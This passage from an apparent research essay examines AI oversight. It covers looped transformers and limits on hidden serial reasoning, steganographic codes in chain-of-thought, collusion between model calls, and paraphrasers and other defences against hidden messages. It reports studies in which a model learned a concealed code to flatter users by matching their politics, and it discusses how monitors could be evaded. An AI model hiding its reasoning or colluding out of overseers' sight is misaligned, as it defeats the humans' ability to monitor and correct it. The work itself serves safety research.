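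Newer work weakens the argument that instability will keep loop counts low. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, traces part of the problem to later loops that overwrite correct intermediate results and can undo a finished solution. Liu proposes a connection that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a model with only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. This model is far smaller and narrower than a large language model, where the computation needed for extra loops could also be used in other ways. But the result shows that thousands of steps without text can be useful on at least one kind of problem.

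Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

### How low a limit has to be

Such a standard would need a numerical limit, and researchers disagree widely about what it should be. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a system still reasons mainly in text if information passes through readable words at least once every 100,000 consecutive operations. He estimates that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 of these operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and stay within the limit.

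Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind are far too loose. He had asked specialists in circuit theory, and their shared view so far was that a limit on depth helps only if it is very low. If the depth is in the hundreds, he wrote, "this is a fake bound". (He probably meant hundreds of layers, since even existing models go through more than a hundred operations for each token.)

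The shuffling example shows why a limit in the hundreds might exclude so little. Each extra round of pairing doubles the number of shuffles a wide enough network can cover, so twenty rounds are enough for about a million. A low limit on depth therefore excludes long calculations only when they can't be rearranged in this way. Repeated squaring is believed to be one such calculation, but nobody knows how much of the reasoning behind a harmful plan resembles it.

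Irving's objection applies to ordinary models too. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once, and is not obviously harder to monitor. If a depth in the hundreds of layers gives no assurance, looping did not create the problem, although it makes greater depths easier to reach.

How much depth is dangerous also depends on how much hidden reasoning a model would need to escape oversight. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough to work out a robust plan, but that ten or twenty times might be. Joey Yudelson, who commented on a draft of the post, used models' time horizons without chain of thought to estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its success at evading monitors in one standard test. Both figures are rough guesses, and they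 concern added layers more than repeated ones.

### Stored results shared between loops

Another objection is that a small number of loops per token may not limit hidden reasoning at all, depending on how the model stores its intermediate results.

Nanbeige, which runs its 22 layers twice for each token, keeps a separate store for each pass. The first pass on a new token can read what the first pass stored for earlier tokens, but not what the second pass stored. As in an ordinary transformer, results from the late layers can return to the early layers only through the written token, so the longest path of computation that doesn't go through text is 44 layers, however much the model writes.

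If the second pass overwrites the results of the first, the first pass for the next token reads what the second pass produced for the previous one. A chain of reasoning can then pass through another 22 layers with each new token. Over 1,000 tokens, the silent path grows to about 22,000 layers, although every token still gets only two passes. The model has to keep writing to extend the chain, but the text need not contain any of the reasoning.

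Sharing can break the limit when it lets early passes read late results, which Huginn allows as an option to save memory. If later passes only reuse what the first pass stored, nothing returns to an earlier stage and the limit holds.

Sharing stored results between passes saves memory, because separate stores take up more with each pass. The Nanbeige team halved the memory needed for stored results by sharing them, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate stores. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) describes a more selective approach, in which the model learns which stored results to reuse across layers and loops. In one version, each loop reads results that the preceding loop stored for earlier tokens. That version can generate text with a single pass per token and go beyond the number of loops it had in training, which suggests that the loops in effect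 continue from one token to the next. A related version with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 2.1 percentage points higher than an ordinary model across ten tasks.

In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes a design meant to produce this growth. Part of the network, the decoder, carries its final internal state from each token to the next. If the decoder has 30 layers, a path through 1,000 tokens passes through 30,000 layers, while the computation per token stays the same. Zhang calls this "infinite temporal depth" and acknowledges that nobody has established whether it improves reasoning.

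Pachocki's statement may already exclude such designs, but he did not specify how he was counting depth. If he was counting the longest path between any two readable points, which is how opaque serial depth is measured, a path that grew with every token would soon have taken Astra far beyond twice GPT-4's depth. If he was counting the layers that a single token passes through, the statement would be true even of a model with no limit on its hidden reasoning. He has promised more details of the architecture.

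Even a full count of a model's depth would not replace tests of the finished model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking both depth and monitorability, since depth is easier to define and it is unclear what tasks and prompts a test of monitorability should use. Measuring depth would reveal a path that grows with every token, even if the first models with such a path made little use of it. But it would have given little warning of the improvement AISI measured in Astra if most of that improvement came from better use of the same number of layers.

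## Whether the written steps could carry hidden messages

Limiting how much a model can compute without writing forces it to write out long chains of reasoning, but the written tokens may not carry their ordinary meaning. The model could still use steganography, making its answer depend on information hidden in the steps rather than on what a reader would understand from them.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) gives a small example of a model hiding a reasoning step in its text. GPT-3.5-Turbo was given political questions from users with short biographies. A user might mention a birth year and add that they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To flatter the user with agreement, the model has to work out which election that was. A version trained to answer at once matched the user's politics 54% of the time, little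 better than guessing. Another version learned a simple code in which an innocent-looking part of its text stood for the election year. It matched the user's politics 80% of the time without mentioning any election. The gain disappeared when the same text bore no relation to the year, so it came from the hidden step. The code was hard to learn even with 2,000 examples, and the model failed to use it accurately after two of the six training runs.

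Tests that delete or replace the written reasoning would not expose a code hidden in it, and neither would measures of depth. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a model skilled at steganography could in principle sustain a hidden chain of thought as long as its number of layers multiplied by its number of tokens. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, the chain could be 60,000 layers long instead of 60.

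### What separate calls would need

Two calls can exchange a hidden message only if both use the same code. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) explains that the sender and receiver must agree on the possible messages and on how to write and read them. If they cannot arrange this openly, they must already share a code or arrive at the same one independently, as two people who lose each other in a strange city may both head for the main station.

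Calls to the same model have a large advantage over calls to different models in passing hidden messages, because they share all their knowledge and habits, including any code the model learned in training. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, argues that different models would naturally communicate in ordinary language, and that a model whose weights no longer change cannot learn a new code from the others.

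The text also needs room for a message, meaning choices the writer can make without making the text worse. A choice between two equally likely options can carry one bit, and a choice among eight can carry three. Roger and Greenblatt estimated how much choice there was in answers from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Answers to open-ended requests averaged 783 bits of choice in 1,274 characters, and answers to mathematics questions averaged 521 bits in 807 characters, or about 0.6 bits per character in both cases. By contrast, the moves and disk positions that MAKER passes on have only one correct form, so they leave no room for a message.

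Splitting a task also makes it harder to get a hidden message to the call that needs it. The call that gives a date for The Shins, for example, contains nothing about the comparison with Paramore, so it has little information worth hiding. It also has no information about which call will receive its answer. A useful hidden message has to start in a call that contains something worth hiding, and the model has to put it in the text that gets copied to the call that needs it. Schulz calls this a routing problem and expects it to make steganography more difficult.

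Finally, the calls may have to compute with the hidden content. To do this, a model has to read the previous hidden result, work out the next one and hide that too, while writing sensible text about something else. It cannot write this work out openly, so it has to do it within its forward passes. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models learn to pass hidden messages much more easily than to reason in them, except where the visible task leaves many arbitrary choices. GPT-6 Astra can control the form of its reasoning, but in OpenAI's tests it could not hide long calculations from a monitor. In a system of separate calls, it is therefore more realistic to worry that one call will secretly pass a finished conclusion to another than that a whole chain of calls will reason in hidden messages.

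### A contest between a hider and a rewriter

A designer can try to destroy hidden messages with a paraphraser, a second model that rewords the text before any model call uses it. In a chain of subanswers, a program would send each one through the paraphraser and copy only the new wording into the next prompt. This should remove any message that depends on the original wording while keeping the plain content.

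Roger and Greenblatt tested this as a contest with four steps:

1. A hider receives a question and a random string of bits. It writes an answer that contains the bits in hidden form.
2. A rewriter rewords the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the code tries to recover the bits from the new wording.
4. GPT-4 judges the answer before and after rewording, so that neither side can succeed by ruining it.

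The researchers wanted to overestimate the danger, so they built the hiders and decoders as programs that could call language models any number of times. In most of the tests, they used a weaker model for the rewriter (GPT-3.5-Turbo) than for the hider (GPT-4). A rewriter as capable as the hider might decipher the code and preserve it, so the method relies on a model too weak to use steganography itself. One version of the rewriter was instructed to keep the meaning intact. Another was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it.

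The score is the number of bits that get through on average. If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers all of it in a fraction f of cases, the estimate is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For example, if the decoder recovers a 30-bit message 5% of the time, C is about 1.2 bits. The formula counts a partly recovered message as not recovered, so it can underestimate the capacity, but two other estimation methods gave similar results.

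Before rewording, some codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After rewording, almost every code carried fewer than two bits, and only the codes that damaged the answers most carried more than one. Answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 characters, and Roger and Greenblatt summarise the result as no more than 3 bits per kilobyte (about a thousand characters). This figure assumes that the rewriter sees the question and that developers also penalise answers that look abnormal. Without such a penalty, a long message in a blatant code can sometimes survive rewording intact.

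On mathematics questions, GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's, even after the weaker model had reworded them. On open-ended requests, the quality score of the reworded answers fell by 8%. The judge rated how good the answers looked, and the researchers ignored whether the final mathematical answer was right, so these results don't measure accuracy.

At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo reword GPT-4's output added 5% to the cost. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so rewording made users wait 50% longer. The delay matters in a chain of calls, since each call has to wait for the previous call's output to be reworded.

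A weak paraphraser also has trouble with difficult material. It may be unable to tell which changes to a computer program are safe, or it may flag a choice as possibly carrying information but fail to produce an equally good alternative. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising models for unusual choices when a standard one exists. They tested only chat requests and mathematics questions, and expected code and scientific writing to be harder to reword.

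### How much a chain of short subanswers could carry

Suppose a model splits a question into subquestions and gets back ten subanswers of 100 characters each. That is about a kilobyte of text, which after rewording could carry about 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight messages. Two of the bits could indicate a preferred answer to a four-option question, and the third could signal something else, such as whether the system seems to be under test.

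Three bits are too few to pass on most intermediate results. A year from the past century takes 6.6 bits, and hiding it would take 2.2 kilobytes of text. The positions of the 20 disks in MAKER's puzzle take 20 × log₂ 3 = 31.7 bits, and hiding them would take more than 10 kilobytes of text at every move.

Only a call that reads all ten subanswers, like the last call in factored decomposition, can receive the full 3 bits. If each call reads only the text of the call before it, at most 0.3 bits can pass at each step. Even so, 0.3 bits can raise the accuracy of a guess about a yes-or-no question from 50% to about 81%. A subanswer as short as "The Shins formed in 1996." can raise it to about 66%. The signal fades quickly when calls relay it. If each of ten successive calls reads the hidden bit correctly 81% of the time, the last one is right only 50.4% of the time.

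The next table applies the same rate to other designs, assuming four characters per token. Its last column shows how much free choice the text would contain, at 0.6 bits per character, if nobody reworded it.

| Text that later steps can read | Characters | Bits after rewording | Bits without rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 150 tokens (Viteri and colleagues) | 600 | 2 | 360 |
| Ten short subanswers | 1,000 | 3 | 600 |
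| Summary of 1,000 tokens (Yan and colleagues) | 4,000 | 12 | 2,400 |
| Carryover of 4,000 tokens (Delethink) | 16,000 | 48 | 9,600 |
| Ordinary reasoning of 24,000 tokens | 96,000 | 288 | 57,600 |

At eight bits per character of plain text, 48 bits is a six-letter word and 9,600 bits is a long paragraph. If each carryover were reworded, it could therefore hide only a single word instead of a detailed plan.

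These numbers show the scale of the problem but don't set limits for current systems. They come from chat and mathematics answers by 2023 models, and from codes that people designed. Later models might find better codes, and later paraphrasers might remove more. Roger and Greenblatt were most concerned about a widening gap between the strongest available model and the strongest one that cannot do steganography, since a much weaker paraphraser would also do more damage to the text.

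Small messages can also add up. Some of the recursive systems in the earlier examples made thousands of calls for one question. If a single call read 5,000 reworded replies of 100 characters each, it could in theory collect 1,500 bits, although the calls writing the replies would need a way to divide the message among themselves.

### Training a model on reworded reasoning

The contest measures how much information a code could carry, but not whether any real model uses one. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, looked for evidence of such a code in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic. He collected 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning from an early version of the model and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them. He then trained one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, to imitate the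 original texts, and another copy to imitate the reworded ones. If the original reasoning had depended on a code in its wording, the second copy should have done worse.

The two copies were almost equally accurate on competition-style mathematics problems, and the same comparison with four weaker base models also showed little difference. Copies that learned to write nothing before the answer, or to count from 1 to 3,000, did badly. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, and the extra computation from writing more tokens could not replace it.

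In a reply to a comment, Roger estimated how much hidden content could still have contributed. He thought rewording must have broken at least a fifth of any link between the form of the text and the answer. If so, hidden content would account for at most five times the difference between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. He acknowledged the estimate is rough, because a small amount of readable reasoning might produce most of the gain and leave the rest of the text free for other uses.

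The model was also allowed to write at length, so it was under little pressure to pack more meaning into fewer words. The experiment is weaker evidence about models that developers train to keep their reasoning short.

By early 2026, Anthropic had used the same test on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that the test's results are hard to interpret. If the two copies do equally well, the original model may not have used a code, the rewording may have left the code in place, or the base model may have failed to learn the code from the examples. If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, the rewriter may have removed some real reasoning rather than a code.

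To test how well rewording removes hidden signals, they trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly encoded one fact about the applicant, and then to decide on the loan from the summary. That fact determined the right decision. They tested six signals, two each in the layout, wording and meaning of the summary. Without rewording, the model always made the right decision. The table shows how often it was still right after rewording, when guessing would give about 50%. The mild rewriter followed instructions adapted from Roger's, and the strong one was instructed to disrupt every possible hidden signal.

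| Location of the signal | After mild rewording | After strong rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Mild rewording removed only one of the six signals. Strong rewording was much better at removing signals in layout and wording, but it changed the content of 12–24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. On summaries with no hidden signal, it also lowered the share of correct rejections from 67% to 59%, because vague phrases replaced the figures that counted against an applicant.

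Neither rewriter could do much to remove signals hidden in the meaning, because both were supposed to preserve it. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) likewise found that messages hidden in the meaning survive rewording better than messages hidden in the choice of words.

These results do not contradict the 2023 figure of 3 bits per kilobyte, though they look worse for the paraphraser because the loan decision required only one bit. Each summary hid a single bit, and Roger and Greenblatt had also found that about one bit could survive in an answer.

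### Comparing the model with an outside reader

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on rewording. They give the same written reasoning to the model that produced it and to an outside model of similar ability, and measure how much it helps each of them with a chosen question. The gap is

gap = 1 − (gain for the outside model) / (gain for the original model)

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track a series of coin flips using private words. The model's notes raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points but raised the accuracy of a model that did not know the words by only about 4. The second model therefore missed about 92% of the benefit, a gap of 0.92. When the outside reader was a copy of the same model, the gap was close to zero. Viteri and colleagues had earlier applied a similar idea, showing that GPT-2 could use their model's reasoning.

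The measure works only if the tester knows what to ask. Reasoning may be fully readable as an answer to a mathematics problem and still hide whether the model thinks it is being tested. The outside reader also has to be about as capable as the original model, because a weaker reader may fail even when there is no code. A gap of zero means only that other capable models can read the code too. In one loan experiment, the tone of a summary revealed the applicant's nationality. Any capable model could pick up the signal, so there was no gap, but a person skimming the summary might still have missed it.

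The same measure can help train a better paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for rewording the coin-flip notes so that the outside model could use them too, and penalised it when the original model's answer changed. The gap nearly vanished. The paraphraser had learned to put the hidden content into words that others could understand, rather than delete it. So far this has worked only on a simple task with a code the researchers had planted.

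### When the model trains alongside its paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would finish training the model before they built the paraphraser, so the model could not adapt to it. If developers use the paraphraser during training, the model is rewarded for any hidden message that survives paraphrasing and improves the answer, so it may learn codes that pass through. Schulz cites an experiment in which two models trained against a paraphraser still learned to exchange messages.

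Training with a paraphraser may discourage the model from developing a private dialect. If the model's language drifts so far that the paraphraser can no longer follow it, rewording will garble the reasoning and the answers will get worse, so training pushes the model back towards language that another model understands. However, the same setup may also encourage the model to use a concealed code.

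Schulz suggests training the model without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. But the model then has to continue from text unlike any it has written. In Roger's early trials, merely asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 7%. Further training with the paraphraser could help the model adjust, but would again let it learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz also suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying a very different one, in the hope that a code fitted to the first will fail with the second.

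Freezing the reader, so that its weights no longer change, deals with the problem more directly. In one proposal that Schulz describes, the model in training writes part of the reasoning, then hands over at a random point to a frozen model that has to finish the task. The frozen model cannot learn a new code, so the model in training does best by writing something the frozen model already understands. Nobody had built this system when Schulz described it. The method might prevent the model in training from learning to reason more briefly, and might slow its learning overall.

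A model also needs some incentive to hide its reasoning, because a code only adds work if nothing penalises stating the answer openly. According to Schulz, the clearest incentive arises when developers use monitors during training. If a monitor penalises reasoning about certain topics, the model may invent other words for them. If it penalises everything that looks suspicious or incomprehensible, training favours innocent-looking text that conceals the reasoning. Training a model to write clean reasoning may therefore create the problem that the paraphraser is meant to solve. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody had observed this kind of hidden reasoning in a publicly used model as of September 2026.

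### Undetectable messages in theory

Careful reading cannot rule out steganography in general. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that a sender and a receiver who share a secret key can exchange hidden messages without changing the probability of any text, so no statistical test can reliably detect them. Their proof covers simplified texts in which each symbol is independent of the others. Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish a language model's ordinary answers from answers that hide a message. The hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

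Zamir's method is hard to use in short messages between calls, because it needs about as many bits of free choice as the key has before it can hide anything. With a typical 128-bit key and 0.6 bits of choice per character, that takes roughly 200 characters, which is longer than most of the subanswers in the examples above. A model whose output is fully predictable cannot hide anything undetectably. The method is also not very robust to edits. Zamir's proof concerns a program added to a language model, so it does not show that a model could do the same by itself.

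The paraphraser may be able to destroy a hidden message that nobody can detect, because it only has to vary everything that could have been written differently. The theoretical case for this comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), which proves that someone can remove a hidden mark from a text if they can make small changes that preserve its quality and can check that quality as they go.

Motwani and colleagues prove a limit on what paraphrasing can remove. Even after ideal paraphrasing, a hidden message can carry as much information as the writer's free choices of meaning allow. If a model call can choose among eight equally useful things to say, its choice can carry three bits, and a faithful paraphraser has to preserve that choice. A designer can remove those bits only by giving the call fewer choices.

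### The most and least exposed designs

The number of free choices differs greatly between designs. MAKER is the least exposed to hidden messages of the designs described here, because the messages between its calls leave no free choices.

Systems that leave the last step to an ordinary program, like the checklists of Somov and colleagues, are also well protected at that step, because a program that applies a fixed rule cannot decode a hidden message. Only the ticked items affect the result. The model still chooses which items to tick, but each item has a visible meaning that someone can check.

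Factored decomposition poses an intermediate risk of hidden messages. The calls that answer subquestions receive little information about the larger task, and their answers are short. The call that writes the subquestions has more information, but a hidden message from it to the last call would be of little use, because both calls receive the original question and run on the same model. If a designer hides the question from the last call to make the written steps necessary, a hidden message becomes more useful. It would then be worthwhile to reword the subquestions and subanswers and to use a different model for the last call.

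The notes of Viteri and colleagues are short, but even 150 tokens leave far more room than a hidden answer needs. The sum of fifteen numbers below 100 fits into 11 bits, and the text has about 360 bits of free choice. The writer and the reader also train together. But the model gains nothing by hiding an answer it may state openly, which protects this design. That protection would weaken if developers began to penalise certain content in the notes.

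When a recursive system lets a model write its own instructions, code and replies, the model has many choices about what to say, and those choices could carry hidden messages. A paraphraser cannot safely reword the code. These systems also often call copies of the same model. Training those copies together on the final result, as some developers now do to improve delegation, would give them a chance to develop a way of passing hidden messages to each other.

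Designs in which a model writes long, free-form reasoning for itself are the most vulnerable to hidden messages. Delethink passes on thousands of tokens at each cut, and its training does not penalise unusual language. Ordinary reasoning under a limit on depth leaves even more text, all of it visible to the network that wrote it. Having a separate model rewrite the text carried over, much as Yan and colleagues did with their summaries, would remove much of any message hidden in the wording, but not one hidden in the choice of which results to carry forward.
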